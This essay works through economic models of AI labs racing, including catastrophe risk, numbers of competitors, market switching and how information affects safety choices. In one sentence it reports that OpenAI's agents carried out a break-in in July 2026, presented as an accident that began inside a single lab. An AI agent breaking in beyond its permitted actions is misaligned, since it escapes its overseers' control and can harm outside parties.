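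The fit also fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, since no value of κ then makes labs settle on a 50 per cent research share. If κ stays at 0.075, they race even harder, because a short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so delay adds more exposure.

Gan's results are more useful for showing how the outcome changes with κ. When κ is halved, labs put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. When κ is doubled, they put all the computing power not used for safety research into capability research, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. A policy that made a head start less valuable could therefore slow the race considerably, even without limiting speed directly.

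### Two labs or five

The hurdle also depends on the number of labs. Gan first assumes that when all labs move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard at that speed doesn't depend on how many there are. With more labs, each one then contributes a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. In an alternative version, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, so the total rises with the number of labs. The last column gives the hurdles for that version, calculated from Gan's formula.

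| Labs | Hurdle, fixed total hazard (% a month) | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Hurdle, fixed hazard per lab (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 53 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 75 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 81 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 81 | 7.5 |

If the total hazard is fixed, each extra lab makes the others race harder until, at four labs, they reach the limit of their computing power. If the hazard per lab is fixed, the hurdle peaks at three labs but changes little as labs are added. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tried, because each lab adds its own hazard.

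A different model supports the view that more competitors are worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. When the same pool is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

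They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The effect of giving firms more resources also depends on the critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

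A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding competitors. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, and the chance of disaster depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If strength matters enough in deciding who wins, every player drops all restrictions, even when winning is worth very little compared with surviving. This much agrees with Gan. But if a player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a disaster, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

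A single step rarely decides a contest with many players. In the simplest version of Polborn's contest, a 1 per cent gain in strength raises a player's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, but by only 0.16 points against four. The danger from that step doesn't shrink in the same way, because the player who goes furthest sets the risk for everyone.

Which result applies to AI depends on where a disaster would come from. If any lab might lose control of its own system, the labs' risks add up and extra labs are dangerous. If only the most capable or least restricted system matters, Polborn's first model is closer. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is one example of an accident that began inside a single lab, which favours adding the risks up.

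### How winner-take-all the market is

The models don't measure contest sensitivity, so the evidence has to come from the market. Business customers switch quickly. Databricks publishes an index of traffic through its gateway, which companies use to access models from many suppliers. According to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 7.2 to 38 per cent of proprietary-model traffic in six weeks of autumn 2026. Anthropic had led at mid-year, then OpenAI gained ground with its GPT-6 models, and Opus 5.5 put Anthropic ahead again.

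The best model doesn't necessarily attract the most traffic, either. During the same six weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5 to 0.6 per cent of the traffic, although it scored highest on Databricks' own coding test. It cost $7.47 per task, compared with $1.62 for Opus 5.5. Some of the movement was therefore between Anthropic's own models, so the figures overstate how fast customers change labs.

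Many customers pay more than one lab. Ramp, which provides payment cards to American businesses, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8 per cent of these customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, while only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI.

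Changing the model inside a finished product is harder. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey in which 47 per cent of respondents said their company had replaced such a model in the past year. Of these, 70 per cent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45 per cent said either that performance fell and the application needed rework or that the company went back to the old model. This extra work gives the first supplier some protection, but evidently not enough to stop nearly half of companies from switching.

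Newcomers can still catch up. Meta released its first frontier model in October 2026, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), and three days later gave away an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. The share of businesses paying Elon Musk's SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 per cent. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the Databricks traffic rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. Patience notes that these models can hold down everyone's prices without winning much of the market. Kharazian found that the average price of AI use fell by 21 per cent in one month.

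There is evidence on the other side. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies take 70 per cent of business spending on AI coding and that one is pulling away. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also finds meaningful concentration among the companies that make models. In Kharazian's data, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic account for 69.5 per cent of spending. Anthropic was able to take a hard line on discounts, although The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* says this gave OpenAI an opening.

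These figures indicate that a lab gains a great deal from being among the leaders but much less from being first among them, so the market is far from winner-take-all. A lab that releases a better model can win many customers within weeks, but it can lose them just as fast when a rival responds.

Quick switching limits what a lab can gain by cheating on a slowdown, since its extra customers may leave once the others catch up. But a lab that slows down alone also loses sales almost at once. Gan's model omits this loss because its labs care only about what they have at the end of the takeoff. If the leading labs all slow down, customers can still move to open-weight models from developers outside the agreement.

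### If AI does the research

Evidence from today's customers may not predict the size of the prize at the end of a takeoff. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI could be left behind for good. His argument assumes that automated research would turn a short lead into a large gap in capability.

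In Gan's calibration, research is ten times as productive at the end of the takeoff as at the start for the same computing power, and racing labs cover the second half of the distance in the last 3 of the 18 months. A lab following the same path two months behind the leader trails by 3 per cent of the total distance after the leader's first two months, but by 40 per cent when the leader finishes.

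Yet κ stays constant in Gan's model, so those two months improve the leader's odds by the same 16 per cent whenever they occur. That is reasonable if customers will wait two months for the second lab, as they often do now. It is less reasonable if the leader can use its temporary advantage to shut the follower out, for instance by buying up scarce chips or keeping its best model for its own research. Customers can't restrain a lab by switching to a competitor if the lab no longer needs their money. The contest would then become more sensitive to a lead as the takeoff went on, making a late breach even more tempting.

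Alternatively, the follower may arrive two months later and sell much the same thing. No market evidence can settle this yet, because nobody has seen the end of a takeoff. But labs act on what they expect, so if they believe a two-month lead will decide everything, they will behave as though κ were high, even while their customers change suppliers every few weeks.

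## Adding a disaster that would hit every racer

A disaster that would put every lab out of business gives each lab a reason to slow down only if slowing down makes the disaster less likely. A lab that stops alone is still exposed to its rivals' work, so the effect of a shared danger depends on how those rivals respond when one lab holds back. Economists who make different assumptions about that response reach opposite conclusions. In the models below, rivals see each other's moves immediately.

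### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends only on the leading firm's capability, and it ends when both firms have stopped. The model works as if disaster strikes when capability crosses a line that nobody can see in advance, so firms that have reached a level safely can stay there and keep their profits.

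Suppose a firm's rival is standing still and the firm is deciding whether to continue development for another month. If doing so would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent but carries a 2 per cent risk of losing them, the firm should continue. If the risk is 4 per cent, it should stop. In general, it should continue while the proportional gain from more capability exceeds the risk of losing those profits. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

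The *ceiling* is the level at which this rule first tells a firm to stop when its rival is standing still beside it. Fudenberg and Koh work it out for firms that divide a market according to their capabilities. Counting time in years, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 with a firm's own capability, and a one-year lead multiplies the firm's odds by *e*^γ, where γ is the contest sensitivity. When the firms are level, the proportional gain from going further is 0.3 + γ/2. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4, so the ceiling *t* solves

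0.3 + γ/2 = 0.2*e*^(0.4*t*).

| Contest sensitivity γ | Ceiling (years of racing) | Hazard at the ceiling (a year) | Chance of disaster by then (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (evenly split prize) | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 0.55 | 58 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78 |

If the two firms could choose a stopping point together, they would stop at 1.01 whatever γ was, because firms that stay level as they advance take no customers from each other. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, stopping there makes each firm worth 10.5 times its initial yearly profit. Racing to 3.47 makes each worth 7.3 times that profit, less than the 10 times it would be worth if neither had started.

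### Why the race stops at the ceiling

The proof that no equilibrium passes the ceiling works backwards from a firm that is racing alone.

1. Suppose A has already stopped and B reaches the ceiling. B now faces exactly the choice in the stopping rule, so it stops. If A stopped further back, B has no stronger reason to go on, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a distant rival never makes extra capability proportionally more valuable than a close one does.
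2. Suppose both firms reach the ceiling still racing. If A stops, B sees this and stops too, for the reason in step 1. A then keeps its current profits in safety.
3. If A goes on instead, the best it can hope for is that B stands still. But even then A would do better by stopping, and if B also advances, A's profits are lower and the danger may last longer. So A stops, and B follows.

The argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see that it has stopped, and the last firm still racing also prefers to stop.

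Beyond the ceiling, the firms are in an assurance game, and they solve it because each can see the other's move. Before the ceiling, each firm is tempted to continue if the other stops, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If A stopped at 1.01 in the example with γ = 1, B would continue alone to about 2.34 and take 79 per cent of the market. A couldn't punish B by starting again, so A doesn't stop there.

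Some equilibria end below the ceiling, but none ends before the point where a firm would stop if its rival stayed at the starting point. With γ = 1, this lower limit is about 1.91, where the chance of disaster is already 44 per cent. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, one firm chooses its stopping date first and the other responds. Both reach the ceiling when γ is 1. Once γ passes about 1.8, one stops early and the other goes further but still stops below the ceiling.

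A more dangerous technology shortens this race. If the hazard at every level doubles, the ceiling halves to 1.73. The chance of disaster falls only from 78 to 63 per cent, because each step the firms still take is more dangerous. If the hazard is four times as high, neither firm starts.

### When the danger outlasts the race

These results change if the technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it. A lab that pauses training still has its existing models, which somebody could steal or misuse. In this case, a firm bears the hazard it has already created whether it stops or not, so going further costs it only the *increase* in the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that it should then stop when its proportional gain is no greater than

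(growth of the hazard per year) / (discount rate + hazard).

With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the ceiling for an evenly split prize happens to stay at 1.01. But with γ = 1 there is no ceiling, because the gain from continuing is 0.8 and the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4.

This version splits the prize evenly again and adds a hazard of 0.1 a year at every level of capability. If stopping ends the danger, the firms don't start the race. If the danger persists after they stop, the ceiling rises from 1.01 to 2.75, because the added hazard makes the firms' future less valuable and gives them less reason to protect it. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

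### When labs can speed up again

The proof of the ceiling fails if labs can resume after a pause, as real labs can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, at less than full speed, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive, may grow with the gap, and continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

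In their example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. The discount rate is 3, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms pace along the safety threshold, they face no hazard, and their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Each is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow at 1, but they face the hazard. At a hazard of 0.9, each is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

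In the example, the hazard rises as the firms move away from the threshold. The 0.9 is an *effective hazard*, meaning the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. It determines which kind of behaviour can be an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | Example | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
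| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

The cutoffs come from what a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety. Its growth falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If its rival also slows, the firm avoids 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 of damage from the rival's progress, leaving a net loss of 0.5. Both firms therefore prefer pacing if the hazard they avoid is greater than 0.5. Against a rival that always races, the firm loses the full 1.0, so slowing is worthwhile only at a higher hazard.

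In the middle region, two firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader paces until the rival draws level and then races again, its payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races from the beginning. Pacing is slightly worse because the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

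The pacing equilibrium also requires the leader to give up its lead. The follower races until it catches up, while the leader holds back or pauses, and then the two pace together. But if they start too far above the safety threshold, they keep racing instead of waiting for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level will wait only if they are within 0.062 of the threshold, a distance they would cover in an eighth of a unit of time by racing.

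Only the ratios between these rates matter. If a unit of time is 30 years, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year and the two cutoffs are hazards of 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year. These hazards are low because the cutoffs rise in proportion to the growth in profits from racing, which is then only about 3 per cent a year, very slow for AI. If racing doubled both labs' profits every year, they would prefer to pace together only at an effective hazard above 35 per cent a year. However, profits in the model grow at the same rate for ever, and labs that expected growth to level off would have less to gain by racing.

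### What makes pacing easier

When safety advances faster, a firm gives up less by pacing because it can go faster without passing the threshold. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. If safety advances at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If safety advances at only 5 per cent of full speed, the lower cutoff is 0.95 and racing is the only equilibrium. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that it still favours pacing on balance, but a racing equilibrium can remain however close safety comes to full speed.

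Patience helps for a different reason. Capability gets further ahead of safety the longer a race lasts, so the danger is greatest in the later years, and a patient firm gives those years more weight. In the worked example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, which is enough that, of racing and pacing, only pacing remains an equilibrium. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

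Below the lower cutoff, no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least the value of a mutual race, whatever its rival does. If the rival is slower, the danger is the same, because the faster firm sets it, and the faster firm's profits are higher. At a hazard of 0.3, each firm can therefore guarantee itself 0.435 by racing, so it won't accept the 0.400 it would get from pacing. Each firm acts on the hazard it believes in, so a lab that underestimates the danger will race for the same reason as a lab that correctly believes the danger is small.

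### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the race. In the paper's model, two players compete to deploy an AGI. The first to deploy gets the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same loss if it isn't.

Suppose the prize is worth 5, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 20, and deployment costs 1. The player that deploys gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1 on average, and the other player gets −0.2 × 20 = −4. Both payoffs include the expected loss of 4 from disaster, so it cancels out of the comparison. Being first is better by 3, and this would still be true if the disaster lowered each payoff by 100.

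A player would rather be first whenever the prize is above 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these numbers the *suicide region*, because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens this region. If the disaster causes a loss of 100 instead of 20, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 26.25.

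The arithmetic is correct, but it compares deploying with letting the other player deploy and leaves out the case where neither does. Tan defends this omission by saying that the race is already under way and the opponent's acceleration is the default. We can test how much the conclusion depends on this assumption by giving both players 0 if both wait, and an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

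| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A deploys | −1, −4 | −2.5, −2.5 |

A does better by doing whatever B does, whether that is waiting or deploying, so this is an assurance game. The same is true for any prize inside the suicide region when the winner takes everything. Above the region, a player does better by deploying, regardless of what its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for prizes between 6.25 and 11.25. Above 11.25 it is Deadlock, since both players would rather both deploy than both wait. A worse disaster that widens the suicide region turns some of these games into assurance games, which makes a stable slowdown possible.

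The larger the disaster, the less trust the players need in order to wait. With a loss of 20, A should wait if it is at least 60 per cent sure that B will wait. With a loss of 100, it needs to be only 8 per cent sure. The disaster has no effect on a player's choice only if the player is certain its rival will deploy, because it then faces the same loss from the disaster whether it waits or deploys.

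Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back survives if its rival also holds back, and in Tan's formula for that case, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The same formula gives the upper limit of the suicide region with a winner-take-all prize.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also includes the option that nobody builds the system, and works out how large the risk must be for the race to be an assurance game. The risk has to exceed 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if disaster is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect these thresholds, but it does affect how much trust is required. In the table above, if losing to a safe rival is as bad for A as winning is good, A has to be 78 per cent sure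 that B will wait, rather than 60 per cent.

### Why the models disagree

The two models differ mainly in what a player expects its rival to do after it holds back. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival sees the stop and has good reason to stop as well, so stopping at the ceiling removes the danger. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so the danger remains even if a lab waits. A lab that expects this is like a firm in the middle region of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that races because it expects its rival to race.

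The models also differ in what a player has to lose. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits from the technology they already have, and a disaster would end those profits. Tan's players earn nothing until somebody deploys, and whoever comes second then gets little or nothing. The leading labs have large revenues today, which makes them more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms. They would become more like Tan's players if they believed that the first AGI would make everything they had built worthless.

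Third, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the leader's capability. They suspect that if a close follower added nearly as much danger, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for those still in it, and might encourage them to race for longer.

These differences lead to opposite predictions about a serious but survivable accident. Tan expects it to have little effect on the race unless it leads to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize, because its only direct effect is to raise everyone's estimate of the loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, unless the danger persists after everyone stops, a higher estimate of the hazard lowers the ceiling or moves firms from a region where they might race to one where they pace.

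In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a crowded industry race at an expected loss, but a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously still leads its competitors to slow down, according to UChicago Harris.

### Labs that disagree about the danger

The analysis so far assumes that the firms agree on the hazard, but the people who run and advise real labs don't. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, that Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and that Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put its probability at 99.99 per cent,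 according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some of these estimates are for extinction, and others are for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess.

These numbers are chances of an eventual outcome. They can't serve as the hazard in the models because they don't show how much of the risk a slowdown would remove. An executive who believes in a 5 per cent risk may have a very good reason to slow down if two years of safety work would almost eliminate it, while one who believes in a 25 per cent risk that no delay could reduce has no reason to.

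When labs disagree about the danger, the lab that sees the least has the most influence on whether they race. Suppose one firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second firm expects a payoff of at least 0.435 from racing and 0.400 from permanent pacing, so it races. The first firm then races too, because even a hazard of 0.9 is too low to make slowing alone worthwhile.

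The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on what a firm believes about the hazard. In the example with γ = 1, a firm that believes the hazard is half as high as its rival does has a ceiling of 5.20, while its rival's is 3.47. If the more worried firm stops at 3.47, the other continues alone to about 4.40. The proof still holds when the firms know they disagree, but it guarantees only that the race stops by 5.20. If the more worried firm is right about the hazard, the chance of disaster by that point is 97 per cent.

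Evidence would therefore do more for a slowdown by persuading a sceptical lab than by making worried labs more worried. Meta was the most sceptical of the large companies in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) found that Meta's leadership rarely addressed extreme risks and that Mark Zuckerberg and LeCun offered the strongest counter-narrative. That assessment may be out of date, because LeCun has since founded another company and Meta AI's chief scientist signed the July letter.

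Labs that agree AI is dangerous can still disagree about whose AI is the most dangerous. Tan shows that a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to be first, which he calls the *saviour premium*. It equals the loss from disaster multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. In the earlier example, suppose A thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and B's has a 70 per cent chance. The premium is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so A now prefers being first by 5 instead of 3. The size of the disaster doesn't cancel out here, so a larger one makes A more eager to get ahead. If both can still wait, A needs to be 71 per cent sure that B will wait, rather than 60 per cent. If each lab believes it is the careful one, both need more assurance than they would if they trusted each other's safety work.

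### Losses that fall on outsiders

Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about their own profits. A firm that also cared about everyone else would behave as if the hazard were higher. In *Racing to Ruin* with γ = 1, if a firm gives the harm to outsiders as much weight as the loss of its own business, the loss it counts from a disaster doubles and the ceiling falls from 3.47 to 1.73. If it gives the harm to outsiders three times as much weight as the loss of its own business, it doesn't start the race.

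The risk of a disaster restrains the firms in these models only if the disaster would lower their own payoffs. An accident that killed nobody but led governments to close the whole industry would do so, because it would end the firms' profits. The risk of harming millions of people would not restrain them if they could stay in business, did not care about the victims and did not have to pay for the damage.

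## Working out what rivals know of each other's progress

In the models of shared disaster, each lab sees immediately how capable its rivals are and whether they have stopped. Real labs may know only one of these things. An inspector could confirm that a rival's data centres are idle without learning how capable its unreleased AI systems are. A leaked test result could show that a rival is ahead, but not whether it broke an agreement to get there.

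Learning that a rival is complying generally helps a slowdown, if a lab learns it soon enough to act on, because the lab then has less reason to fear being left behind. Learning how much progress the rival has made can help or harm the slowdown.

### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses its *safety*, a number between 0 and 1. Safety is the probability that the team's AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. It also slows the team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and only that team's safety affects the risk of disaster.

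A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − η, where η is its *enmity* towards the rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would then give the follower almost *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − η)*s*. The follower stays behind if

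(1 − η)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/η.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/η), or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, its safety is 0.5. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a lower expected payoff than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. At an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing to the follower, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, low enough that the follower can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. Two teams that know they are exactly level both choose zero safety, and disaster is certain.

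### When knowing is dangerous

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth η*s* to it. But the cut also makes its own victories more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(2η). If that value is more than 1, both teams choose full safety.

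If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team takes more precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one takes more risk to catch up.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams, in per cent:

| Enmity η | Maximum capability µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
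|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now test their own models all the time, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

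When µ is 2, publishing capabilities raises the risk. If capabilities are secret, only a weak team can be a dangerous winner, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. That happens less often than the two teams being close, which is enough to make the winner dangerous if capabilities are public. Once µ is large, doubling it cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are secret but only to about half when they are public.

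The result reverses in the third row, where publication lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, a team that can see its rival is fully safe once it leads by 0.5. A team that can't see its rival would need a capability of 1.5 to be fully safe, but no team has more than 1. At this enmity, publication raises the risk only when µ exceeds about 1.67. So the model doesn't support a general rule that labs should keep their capabilities secret.

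Adding teams always makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, but can make it safer when they are private, because the best of a larger group is less likely to be weak. With private capabilities, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

The teams in this model cannot make agreements, because each chooses its level of safety once and the race then ends. The model therefore shows only how information affects a race that nobody is trying to stop.

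### When a small lead is not decisive

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even the smallest cut in safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, two states compete for a military technology in the same kind of contest as Gan's. A lead of *d* in score multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^(*md*), where *m* is the contest sensitivity, which the paper calls decisiveness.

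Two states that know they are level no longer abandon safety altogether. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning instead of losing is again worth η*s*. The cut also brings a loss of ε/2, as before, so both choose *s* = 2/(*m*η), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, their safety is 0.74 if *m* is 3, 0.37 if *m* is 6 and 0.19 if *m* is 12.

Luck therefore makes openness much less dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At an *m* of 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent. When *m* falls, a small cut in safety no longer wins a close race, so rivals who know they are close become much more cautious. Rivals who know only their own capability expect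 a wider gap, so they change their behaviour less.

All of these risks rise if the loser's experiments are dangerous too, as they can be in AI, because each side then benefits less from its own precautions.

The historical evidence is mixed. In 1957 the Soviet Union demonstrated a narrow lead by launching Sputnik, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme, which fits the prediction for close rivals with public capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues also blame secrecy for the American missile build-up of the same period, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance can't explain most of the build-up, though it might explain how it began.

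Emery-Xu and colleagues expect contest sensitivity to be low early in a race and high near its end. If they are right, the same report on a lab's capabilities could calm its rivals in one year and alarm them a few years later. It would then be risky to set an AI disclosure rule now and leave it unchanged through a takeoff.

### What a rival's silence reveals

A lab learns something even from a rival's silence. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve their inventions in secret. The improvements arrive at random, and either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. Patenting first pays more than coming second, but waiting may lead to a more valuable patent. Each firm knows nothing about its rival's results except that the rival hasn't patented yet.

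Suppose that a rival makes an average of one advance a year and would patent after its second. If it hasn't patented, it has made either no advances or one. After three months without a patent, the chance that it is one advance away from patenting is 20 per cent. After a year the chance is 50 per cent, and after three years it is 75 per cent. The longer the rival goes without patenting, the more likely it is to be only one advance away.

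In the full model, each firm patents once its invention is worth more than some threshold, which falls over time as the firm's fear of being beaten grows. Each firm also knows that its rival's threshold is falling, which gives it another reason to hurry. Eventually each behaves as if any further advance by its rival would end the race.

Races would end even sooner if firms could see each other's results, because each would want to patent just before the other, and the other would respond by planning to patent earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that this process plays out immediately when results are public but only gradually when they are secret, so secret races last longer on average. Secret races still end too early to maximize the firms' joint profit, at least when a firm's payoff depends only on its own invention.

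In AI, the closest equivalent to patenting is releasing a model. A lab that holds a model back for more safety tests may grow more nervous with each month that passes without a release from its rival, and could be even more nervous if it knew exactly what the rival had ready.

But this reading of silence depends on Hopenhayn and Squintani's assumption that each firm knows how much research its rival is doing but not the results. If a lab knew during a slowdown that its rival had stopped training, another month of silence would no longer suggest that the rival had moved a step closer. Confirming that a rival is complying can therefore remove the fear that it is still advancing, and this doesn't require revealing what the rival has built. The lab could still fear that its rival had finished a model before the pause.

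### A warning is also news of progress

Labs sometimes announce their progress. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* finds that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already revealed one. But a lab can also reveal its progress just to warn people.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the software, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding the flaws. A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme that gives security specialists access to its models. OpenAI had started that programme in February, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) points out that the public record can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's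 plans.

In Ding's model, a lab's safety tests may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and the lab can warn the public or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both the lab and its rival. But advanced labs are more likely to find dangerous capabilities, so a warning is also evidence that the lab is advanced, even though it contains no measure of progress. The rival sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research.

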